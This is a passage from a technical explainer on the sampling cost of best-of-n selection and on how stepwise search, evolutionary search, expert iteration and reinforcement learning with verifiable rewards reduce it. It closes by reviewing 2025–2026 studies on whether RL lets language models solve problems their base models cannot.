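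A perfect checker eliminates false acceptances, but the exponential cost of sampling remains. Suppose each proof attempt costs 10 cents, including the check. A theorem that the model proves one time in ten then costs $1 on average to prove, one that it proves one time in 1,000 costs $100, and one that it proves one time in a million costs $100,000.

In simulations on CodeContests problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted output left 5% to 25% of each task's fixed budget unused, with almost no loss in success. Using that remainder on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The gain was small because most of the problems were never solved by any model.

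Imperfect checks can also be worth paying for when p is high. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, a system using GPT-5.4 nano solved 75.5% of the issues at a cost of $0.97 each when it generated eight patches and compared each pair once. Comparing each pair three times raised this to 76.2% for $1.10. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that 89% of the full system's remaining failures had no correct patch among the eight, so a better selector could not have fixed those. Doubling the number of patches to 16 raised coverage by only 0.2 percentage points. Solving many more of these issues would require a model that is more likely to write a correct patch.

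## How do stepwise search and retraining avoid the exponential cost?

Stepwise search and retraining both replace one very improbable selection with a series of fairly probable ones. Stepwise search checks an answer while the model is still writing it and continues only from promising beginnings. Retraining updates the model after each small selection, so the next selection starts from a better model. The total number of samples needed is the sum of what each small selection requires, whereas best-of-n, which selects only once, needs the product. Both methods need some sign of progress before the model has fully mastered the task, but some tasks provide no such sign.

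### Checking every step

Suppose a task has H steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, whatever came before. A complete attempt then succeeds with probability q^H, which is one in 1,024 for ten steps and q = 1/2. A developer who can check only the finished answer needs 1,024 full attempts on average, or 10,240 steps. If a perfect checker examines each step as soon as the model writes it, the model can retry only the step that failed. Each step then takes two tries on average, so the whole task takes about 20 step attempts. For a 20-step task, checking each step takes about 40 step attempts, while checking only the finished answer takes about a million full attempts.

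Both procedures end with the same distribution, the base model restricted to correct answers, which is 6.9 nats from the unrestricted model. Checking each step splits that distance into ten moves of 0.69 nats. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of a single move, so ten small moves require far fewer samples than one large one.

The checks don't have to follow every step. In block-by-block best-of-n, the model writes several candidates for the next block of text, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. For the ten-step task, with a perfect checker and retries until a block passes, the average costs are:

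| Steps per block | Tries per block | Checks in total | Steps written in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 320 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 10,240 |

Longer blocks may still be worth using if they are easier to judge. Checking every step also saves little if the model is already good at each one. At q = 0.95, full attempts at the ten-step task succeed 60% of the time, so checking every step only reduces the average number of steps written from about 17 to 11.

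### What the checker has to know

A useful checker must detect whether a partial answer can still lead to a correct one. A checker of finished work often can't do this. A half-written program will usually fail its test suite, however promising it is. Lean can confirm that a step in a proof is legal, but a legal step may not help complete the proof.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also analyze a search that uses critics and pairwise comparisons to choose each next step. They prove that the chance of failing the whole task is at most the number of steps times the highest chance of failing at any one step. A failure rate below 0.05% at each step is therefore enough to complete 100 steps 95% of the time. If half of the proposals are good, 11 proposals per step will include a good one often enough, and doubling the number of steps adds only one more proposal per step.

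It is harder to choose the good step that reliably. In the analysis, a judge only slightly better than chance is enough, because many votes on the same pair can make up for its weakness. This requires independent votes, but the language-model judges that graded MATH-500 answers tended to repeat the same mistakes.

The ideal signal is the chance that the base model would finish correctly from the current point, called the value of the partial answer. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) consider a search that picks each step with probability proportional to the base model's probability for that step times the value of the partial answer that includes it. If the values are exact, the search produces only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model. The computation it needs depends on how many times as likely it has to make any single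 step, which is two in the ten-step example, while best-of-n has to make the whole answer 1,024 times as likely.

Developers usually can't compute exact values, so they train a network to predict them from the results of many completions. Small errors in its predictions can accumulate. In one example, a model writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is correct. Suppose the network overrates strings that end in a by 10%. The search then picks a about 52.4% of the time, when it should pick a and b equally often. Over 10,000 letters, that makes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, a gap of almost five standard deviations. Every string is still correct, but the search produces a very different selection of them.

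A delay can be worse, because if the network can identify a good step only after the model has written the next one, it doesn't help choose steps, and the output is no better than the base model's. Its score still shows, one step late, that the previous step was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore designed a search, VGB, that sometimes erases steps and tries again. They prove that for a broad class of errors, VGB's accuracy does not get worse as answers get longer. In experiments on balanced strings of brackets and on writing Python tests, it came closer to the target distribution than simpler methods.

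### Evolutionary search

When a task has a graded score, a search can also improve finished answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores its replacements. In each round, the system picks a program from a database, puts it in a prompt along with other good programs and their scores, and asks a language model for an edit. It then scores the edited program and adds it to the database if it is promising.

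The model's weights never change. Better programs accumulate in the database and reach the model through the prompt. The model may be fairly likely to produce a program by editing one that is nearly as good, even if it would almost never write that program from scratch.

On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It needed thousands of samples from the model, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions from smaller models. Some of this efficiency comes from using ordinary computation for much of the search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the programs that AlphaEvolve evolves can be search methods. Each runs for a fixed time, so one sample from the model can produce a program that tests many constructions.

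This approach needs a score that rises gradually as programs get closer to a good solution. If programs score zero until one fully works, the scores give no basis for choosing which programs in the database to build on. Novikov and colleagues also exclude tasks that require experiments by hand, because the loop needs automatic scoring.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, compared three ways to spend 25,600 samples on one problem, all with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They used plain best-of-n, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve called OpenEvolve, and their own method, which trains the model by RL on that single problem, in 50 updates of 512 samples each. On three problems that ask for a numerical bound, the results were:

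| Problem | Best-of-25,600 | OpenEvolve | RL on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |

RL did best on all three, for about $500 a run. Plain sampling did surprisingly well on Erdős's problem, where it beat both OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve's earlier result of 0.380924. This may be partly because each sampled program could run its own numerical search for up to ten minutes. OpenEvolve's long prompts also left too little room for many of the model's answers.

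The gap was much wider when the task was to write fast code for a graphics chip, Nvidia's H100. The best of 25,600 samples ran in 5,390 microseconds, the RL-trained model's best program in 1,161, and the best human entry in an earlier competition in 1,371. The RL method also starts many attempts from earlier solutions, as evolutionary search does, so its advantage does not come from training alone.

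### Training on the winners

Retraining can also split the selection into rounds when nobody can judge partial answers. The simplest version is expert iteration, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n outputs and then repeats the process with the new model.

To see why this is so much cheaper, recall that the best of n samples falls at or below percentile u of the base model's outputs with probability u^n. Suppose a new model imitates that distribution perfectly. The best of n samples from the new model falls at or below the same percentile only if all n of them do, which has probability

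(u^n)^n = u^(n²).

This is exactly what best-of-n² would give with the original model. After T rounds the exponent is n^T, so the final model is as good as best-of-n^T, but training it takes only T × n samples per prompt. With n = 10 and T = 5, that is 50 samples instead of 100,000. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to justify its training method.

Each round of best-of-2 adds up to 0.69 nats, so the number of samples now grows in proportion to the distance:

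| Distance from the base model (nats) | Samples with best-of-n | Samples per prompt with repeated best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60,000 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 62 |

Repeated rounds can also multiply the probability of unwanted outputs. One round of best-of-10 makes any output at most ten times as likely, but five rounds can make it 100,000 times as likely.

Perfect imitation is a very strong assumption, because the new model has to match the whole best-of-n distribution, including excellent outputs that never appeared among the samples. This is plausible if good outputs share features that a model can learn from decent ones. If accurate summaries score higher, for example, a model trained on fairly accurate summaries may start writing very accurate ones. But suppose a problem has a pass-or-fail score and the base model solves it one time in a million. About one in 100,000 batches of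 ten samples will contain a correct answer. The rest give the new model no correct answer to imitate, so repeating the round doesn't help.

Training a model to imitate its best samples can be inefficient, even when those samples are good. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on best-of-n outputs in the ordinary way, it improved only marginally. They got much better results by also using the worst of the n samples, so that the model learned what distinguished the best from the worst. Retraining therefore takes at least T × n samples per prompt, plus the computation for training.

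### From imitation to policy gradients

Best-of-n distillation, from Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, mixes two objectives, one for each direction of the KL divergence between the model and the best-of-n distribution. One direction averages over best-of-n outputs, which gives ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. The other averages over the model's own outputs, which gives a policy gradient, the kind of update that RL uses. A related method, variational best-of-n, uses only the policy-gradient objective.

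Their analysis also shows that the ideal RL solution equals best-of-n when the reward r is the logarithm of an output's percentile u and the KL penalty has strength β = 1/(n − 1), because e^(r/β) is then u^(n−1).

The BOND team tested repeated distillation on summarizing news articles. They trained a model towards the best-of-2 or best-of-4 distribution of a reference copy of itself, and replaced the copy with the current model every 1,000 training steps. These models kept improving, while models trained only to imitate best-of-4, 8 or 16 from the original model stopped improving early. The two approaches earned about the same reward at a given KL divergence from the original model, so repetition allowed further improvement without worsening the trade-off between reward and divergence.

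Policy-gradient RL does the same thing in smaller steps. In GRPO, a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each prompt. The update makes attempts with above-average rewards slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. The next attempts come from the updated model, so later selections build on earlier ones. Training can therefore reach outputs that would have been extremely rare at the start, without any single update requiring an output that is rare under the current model.

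The updates also change how the model handles prompts it hasn't seen. Best-of-n starts over from the base model on each request, while a trained model keeps what it has learned. In *h1* (2025), Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only on chains of grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 69% on a set of 500 harder problems, from 5% to 11% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, and from 23% to 47% on logic puzzles, but fell from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry puzzles.

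### The first reward

RL has an advantage over best-of-n only after an attempt earns a reward. If the reward comes only at the end and the model succeeds with probability p, the first success takes about 1/p attempts on average, just as it does with best-of-n. Until then, every attempt gets the same reward, so none is better than average and GRPO gets no signal from the reward. If p is one in 1,000 and each group has 16 attempts, 98% of groups contain only failures. If p is one in a million, it takes about 60,000 groups on average to get one success.

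Larger groups of attempts help a little. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), raising attempts per problem from 16 to 64 improved every method tested. But even with 64 attempts, models without the paper's preliminary training on reference solutions did worse than models with it. Four times as many attempts only reach problems up to about four times as hard.

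*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that got stuck in this way. The developers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 software issues from SWE-bench. They stabilized the training, but after 146 steps the average reward was 0.18, slightly less than at step 16, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Each attempt involved about ten commands, and it was impossible to tell from the final reward which of them had mattered.

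More sophisticated RL doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small Qwen model a map with ten branches, each ten points long, and asked it for the path to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded. The researchers then trained it with ordinary RL, two methods that reward individual steps, and one that rewards having at least one success among several attempts. Its success rate stayed at zero with all four. All four worked on a map with three branches, each three points long, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

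The step-by-step rewards failed because they depend on the final reward. One method scores a step by whether it raises the share of later completions that succeed, so if every completion fails, all steps look equally bad. A learned checker for stepwise search has the same weakness when its training data come from completions that never succeed.

A model might get around this by learning from reviews of its own failures. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), a small model at first failed all 64 attempts at each of two software tasks. After 40 updates based only on such reviews, it solved them 1.75% and 3.29% of the time. This is limited evidence of improvement, because a model that already had a 1.75% chance of success would fail all 64 attempts about a third of the time.

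### What the base model has to cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) ask in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid this dependence on the base model. They count the outputs that an algorithm draws separately from those it submits for a reward. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the ideal model, which maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, raises the probability of any output relative to the base model. If the ideal model is the base model restricted to its correct answers, the coefficient is 1/p.

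They prove that an algorithm can't be fast on every problem when this coefficient is large. For any algorithm in their framework, there are problems on which it must either request rewards for at least an eighth as many outputs as could possibly exist, or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of

C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2),

where C is the coverage coefficient, β is the strength of the KL penalty and d is the number of adjustable parameters. The rewards here lie on a scale of about 1. When the penalty is weak and there are many parameters, C is usually the smallest of the three and sets the cost.

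The hard problems have a single hidden answer that earns a high reward. The base model rarely produces it, and neither does any other model in the family unless its parameters are already close to the ideal ones. An algorithm can either guess parameters blindly, which takes exponentially many tries, or sample from the base model until the answer appears, which takes about C samples. The theorem still holds when the algorithm can retrain the model and sample from the result, so gradient updates alone don't avoid the exponential cost.

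An algorithm can still request fewer rewards. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling draws many outputs from the base model but, in its first phase, requests rewards only for those that differ enough from outputs already scored. The number of rewards it needs does not depend on C, although the number of samples does. This would help when a person has to grade each output or a test takes hours.

The algorithm can need far fewer samples still if it explores step by step. Under extra assumptions, the number of samples provably depends polynomially on the largest factor by which any single token becomes more likely. A step can also be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof. In the ten-step example, the factor is 2 for each step and 1,024 for the whole answer. The algorithm works backwards from the last step to the first, collecting informative partial answers and learning how promising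 they are.

The result depends on two assumptions. The algorithm must be able to return to a partial answer and continue from it, and the ideal model must belong to a simple family that writes one step at a time, adjusting the base model's probabilities with a linear function of known features. The value of a partial answer is then essentially a linear function of those features, so the algorithm can learn it from a moderate number of examples. A problem with one hidden answer and no clues along the way generally lacks this structure. A model in this family resembles a language model in which only the last layer is trained. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept.

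### Curricula

In practice, developers get the first rewards from easier tasks. If the model is given the first nine steps of the ten-step task, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the last step, it can start after eight steps, and it again succeeds about half the time. Each stage needs only a few attempts to earn a reward, and the total is the sum of the attempts at each stage, as in stepwise search. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the prompt for a hard problem includes part of a solution and the training system reveals less of it as the model improves. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) proves for a simple tree-shaped task that, without a curriculum, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

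Motwani and colleagues tested a curriculum. They linked grade-school problems so that each answer became an input to the next, and they rewarded the model only for the final answer. One model began with single problems and moved up to chains of five, training for 200 steps at each stage. Others trained with the same amount of computation but no curriculum.

| Training | Accuracy on chains of two | Chains of three | Chains of four | Chains of five |
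|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 20% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 37% | 21% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 43% | 20% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed at random | 13% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| One length at a time, up to five | 59% | 36% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Only the curriculum improved accuracy on the longest chains. Training on chains of length up to three raised accuracy on chains of length four from 6.7% to 15.6%, so the next stage began with more than twice as many rewards. In a simplified model of this process, the number of attempts needed for a useful update provably grows exponentially with chain length if training uses only full-length chains, but linearly with a curriculum.

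The results also show that q^H can overestimate accuracy on chains of problems. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems, so it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains if its errors were independent, but it solved only 35%. Carrying a result from one problem to the next seems to be a separate skill, which is presumably why practice on single problems helped so little. Longer chains may therefore require the model to learn something new, though researchers dispute whether RL can extend what a model can solve.

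The random mixture's failure is harder to explain. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that RL on a mixture of easy and hard problems can work in polynomial time without any schedule, because the model moves on from the problems it can already learn to slightly harder ones. If the gaps in difficulty are large, however, the model takes a long time to start improving on the next level. Motwani and colleagues' mixed run may have stopped too soon, or its difficulty levels may have been too far apart.

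The easier problems have to be chosen carefully. Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned to solve maps with ten branches of ten points when half of its training maps had five branches of five. When the easier maps had two branches of five points, the model learned to try two branches and then give up. When they had five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it mastered the easier maps but still failed on the hard ones.

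The best problems may also be easier than a developer would expect. In *Question Begets Question* (2026), a curriculum that grew from competition problems the model solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts worked better than one that grew from problems it solved in 1 to 7. New versions of the harder problems too often produced groups in which every attempt failed. Building stepping stones may also add little when a training set already has a range of difficulties. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared chains of related easy, medium and hard programming problems with unrelated problems of the same difficulty, and found only modest gains from the chains.

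## Does reinforcement learning solve problems that the base model cannot?

RL sometimes lets a model solve problems that its base model failed in hundreds of attempts. In most published comparisons, though, RL mainly makes occasional successes more frequent, and with enough attempts the base model solves about as many problems as the RL-trained one, or more. Researchers disagree about what this means, partly because a model that fails a problem 256 times might still be able to solve it.

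### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RL-trained versions the same problems and many attempts at each. As both models get more attempts, the base model should catch up if RL only makes existing solutions more likely, but stay behind if RL teaches new abilities.

The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Other experiments used programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures. The RL reward always came from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer with the known answer or running a set of tests. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

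The trained models were well ahead on the first attempt. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

The curves can cross even if RL makes no problem impossible. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance per attempt on each of 60 problems, a 1% chance on 30 others and no chance on another ten. RL raises the 20% to 80% but lowers the 1% to 0.1%. The expected numbers of problems solved at least once are:

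| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 |
| 4 | 37 | 60 |
| 16 | 63 | 60 |
| 256 | 88 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 90 |

The trained model does much worse than the base model at 256 attempts because its rare solutions have become rarer. It can still produce them, and with 10,000 attempts the two models do equally well.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

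| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell even on the training problems, so poor generalization can't fully explain the drop. Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. At 128 problems per step, the model had trained on each problem about ten times by step 150 and about 29 times by step 450, so much of the drop in coverage may come from training too long on too few problems.

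The team also compared six RL algorithms on these problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the six trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the new problems, three of them slightly more than the base model's 69.1%. These results support the claim that RL adds little coverage more strongly than the claim that it removes much. RL also left much of the base model's potential unused. The best trained model solved about 28% of the new problems in one attempt, while the base model would have solved 69% with 256 attempts and a perfect checker.

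The results for individual problems are similar. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20. The trained model solved one problem that the base model had not, but failed on four that the base model had solved.

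Some correct answers in mathematics are lucky guesses, so the researchers read solutions to AIME problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for five of the six problems that they could clearly judge. Luck is unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. The researchers also found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical ones, but they checked only two problems.

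Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes existing reasoning more likely without adding anything fundamentally new. They contrasted RL with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. A Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 still solved clearly more problems than its base model as the number of samples, k, grew.

### Support from 2026

Later experiments showed similar crossings. *What Broke & Why* reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that RL "does not expand" what the model can solve.

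*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for how RL can make rare correct solutions rarer. In theory, the ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty raises the chance of a correct answer whenever that chance is above zero. In practice, a group of eight attempts usually doesn't include a solution that appears 1% of the time, so training doesn't reinforce it. Updates on other problems also change the same weights, which can make the solution even less likely.

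To test this, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH three times with ordinary RL and three times with a modified version that kept the model close to its base on problems where a small batch of base attempts had all failed. Ordinary RL raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% on average and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. The modified version raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

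This study adds little independent support. Its pass@1 and pass@256 figures for the base model and the first ordinary RL run are identical to those Yue and colleagues had published on two benchmarks. Zhou describes a run of 1,000 steps and Yue and colleagues describe one of 150, and separate runs would be very unlikely to agree so exactly. Zhou also reports that ordinary RL lost 654 of the rarely solved problems in a larger test but only 201 problems in total, which is impossible if both figures are simple counts. The proposed mechanism is still plausible.

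Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at the problems that RL fixed. They found 29 grade-school problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, when it always picked its most likely next token. They then sampled 64 answers to each from the base model:

| Attempts | Share of the 29 problems solved at least once |
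|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 64 | 100% |

The base model could already solve all of them. But this was an easy test, because a single random attempt succeeded almost a quarter of the time. It shows little about problems that the base model solves one time in a thousand.

Some early gains from RL don't require better reasoning. Du and colleagues trained another small Qwen model and gave its answers a strict score, which required the format rewarded in training, and a lenient score, which didn't. Short RL raised the strict score much more than the lenient one, so the model had mostly learned to format its answers in a way the grader could read. Another 2,000 steps raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the answers themselves, though more slowly.

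### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project on prolonged RL, is the best-known evidence that RL can solve problems the base model cannot. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Yue and colleagues interpret the crossing curves as RL reweighting answers the base model can already produce, while the ProRL team argue that longer training keeps the RL-trained model ahead.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The run used about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The developers kept a small KL penalty but periodically reset its reference point to the current model, so the model could keep moving away from where it had started. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

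*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL's model with its base at large k. Some of the clearest results are for graph coloring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colors:

| Attempts | Standard puzzles: base | Standard puzzles: ProRL | Harder puzzles: base | Harder puzzles: ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 100% | 12% | 96% |
| 8 | 74% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
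| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The trained model solved all the harder puzzles within two attempts, and the base model also solved them all when given 2,048. On these puzzles, ProRL therefore made the model much more reliable but did not increase its coverage.

The results on a version with 20 points look more like a new ability. The base model solved none of these puzzles with either one or two attempts, while the trained model solved 88% with one and 98% with two. But the base model could still have a small chance of solving a puzzle it failed twice. The paper also lists tasks on which coverage shrank after ProRL's training.

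*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests for new abilities more directly. After each pass of RL through the training data, the model gets another 256 attempts at the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before RL. A noticeable fraction became solvable, including some from a benchmark outside the training distribution. As training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

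Some of these gains would probably appear without any training. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails all 256 attempts 28% of the time, and another 256 attempts by the same model would solve the problem 72% of the time. A fair count therefore has to subtract the problems that the model solved before training but failed afterwards, because luck produces gains and losses equally often.

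Real gains are possible even on problems that never earn a reward, because what a model learns from one problem can help with another.

### A curriculum with some help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report much larger gains in coverage. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round they sampled 256 answers to every training problem to see how hard it was for the current model, fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions written by a stronger model, and then ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

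They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems. On average across models and benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary RL varied widely. It raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did, but lowered a Llama model's score on MATH from 74% to 55%.

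Across the five models, the base models failed a problem 256 times in 538 cases. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. They left 350 cases unsolved in total, which implies that they failed only 38 that the base models had solved. Luck alone would almost never produce so large a difference. But these counts don't fully agree with the published percentages. For one Qwen model, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, while the count is 86.

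It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from RL. Training on the worked solutions is a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues found could expand coverage. The study reports no results for a model trained on these solutions without RL.

The base models' scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of AIME 2024 and 12% of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts before training, and 50% and 33% after the curriculum. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 64% of the problems from those two years in 256 attempts without RL. Something in the curriculum study's setup, perhaps the prompt or a limit on answer length, probably lowered its models' scores. Some of the gain may have come from overcoming that limitation.

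### Borrowing a few of RL's decisions

Zhang and colleagues' hybrid, in which the base model borrows about 4% of its tokens from the RL-trained one, also bears on coverage. On 120 AIME problems, with Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Attempts | Base | RL-trained | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

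The base model caught up with the RL-trained one at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid did better than both. Its lead over the RL-trained model was probably real (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 10.7 points). The ranking was the same with Qwen3-8B.

The hybrid probably succeeds because its answers are more varied than the RL-trained model's. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model had an average of 15.6 different openings, the hybrid 9.7 and the RL-trained model 3.2. When attempts resemble one another, an extra attempt is less likely to succeed where the others failed. The RL-trained model's coverage may therefore understate the value of what it learned.

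Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created reasoning the base model lacked, because a model might be able to write things that don't appear in 256 attempts. The hybrid has to run both models at every token.

### Search agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might add more when a model can interact with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a search tool. Each question came with a collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the relevant facts. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the collection up to five times per attempt.

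Some questions needed two independent searches. Others needed dependent ones, such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the agent has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. If the agent may search only once per attempt, more attempts can't make up for the missing second search. The study's measure, PASS@(k,T), therefore depends on the number of attempts, k, and the number of tool rounds allowed in each, T.

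The team trained one copy of the model by RL on 200 questions, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained another on demonstrations of the same 200 questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems of three kinds:

| Test problems | Base solved | RL-trained solved | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
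| Dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the RL-trained agent solved 33.5% on the first attempt, slightly fewer than the base agent's 36.3%. It pulled ahead at around four attempts and led by four percentage points at 64. Usually the opposite happens, with the RL-trained model ahead at first and the base model overtaking it as attempts increase. The agent trained on demonstrations solved three of these questions that the base agent didn't, but failed seven that the base agent solved. The RL-trained agent solved nine that the demonstration-trained agent didn't, and failed only one that the demonstration-trained agent solved.

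The numbers are too small to show that RL beat the base agent. If RL made no difference, each question that changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and six changed questions would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. Ten would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 1 about 2% of the time, so the advantage over training on demonstrations is more convincing, though less so than it looks because the study makes several such comparisons.

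Across both kinds of search questions, the RL agent gained ten and lost two relative to the base agent. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This result is suggestive, but half of it comes from the independent searches, where Zhai and colleagues regard the gain as small. Another agent, which they trained by RL with a small bonus for varied searches, gained four of the dependent-search questions and lost three.

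The agents' search behavior helps explain why training on demonstrations did harm. In 64 attempts at a question whose searches depended on one another, the base agent tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches, the RL-trained agent 45 and the demonstration-trained agent only 15. The base and RL-trained agents both gained little from more than two rounds of searching. RL seems to have made the agent better at turning two searches into a correct answer, but not to have taught it to use longer chains of searches.

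### What "cannot" means

Zhai and colleagues explain their result as RL shifting probability towards the more successful of the base model's existing strategies. Yue and colleagues describe the effect of RL in much the same way, yet conclude that it adds no new abilities. The two teams disagree mainly about whether this shift counts as a new ability.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the solution to a problem given an astronomical number of attempts, so strictly speaking no problem is impossible for a base model. In these experiments, "cannot" means "did not in k attempts", and k varies. With 95% confidence, 64 failures in a row show only that the chance of success is below 4.6% per attempt, and 256 failures that it is below 1.2%.

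Suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.5% to 50% per attempt. If researchers give the base model 64 attempts, there is a 73% chance that it fails every time, in which case they would probably report that RL created a new ability. If they give it 1,024 attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, and they would report that RL only made an existing solution more likely, even though RL changed the model in the same way.

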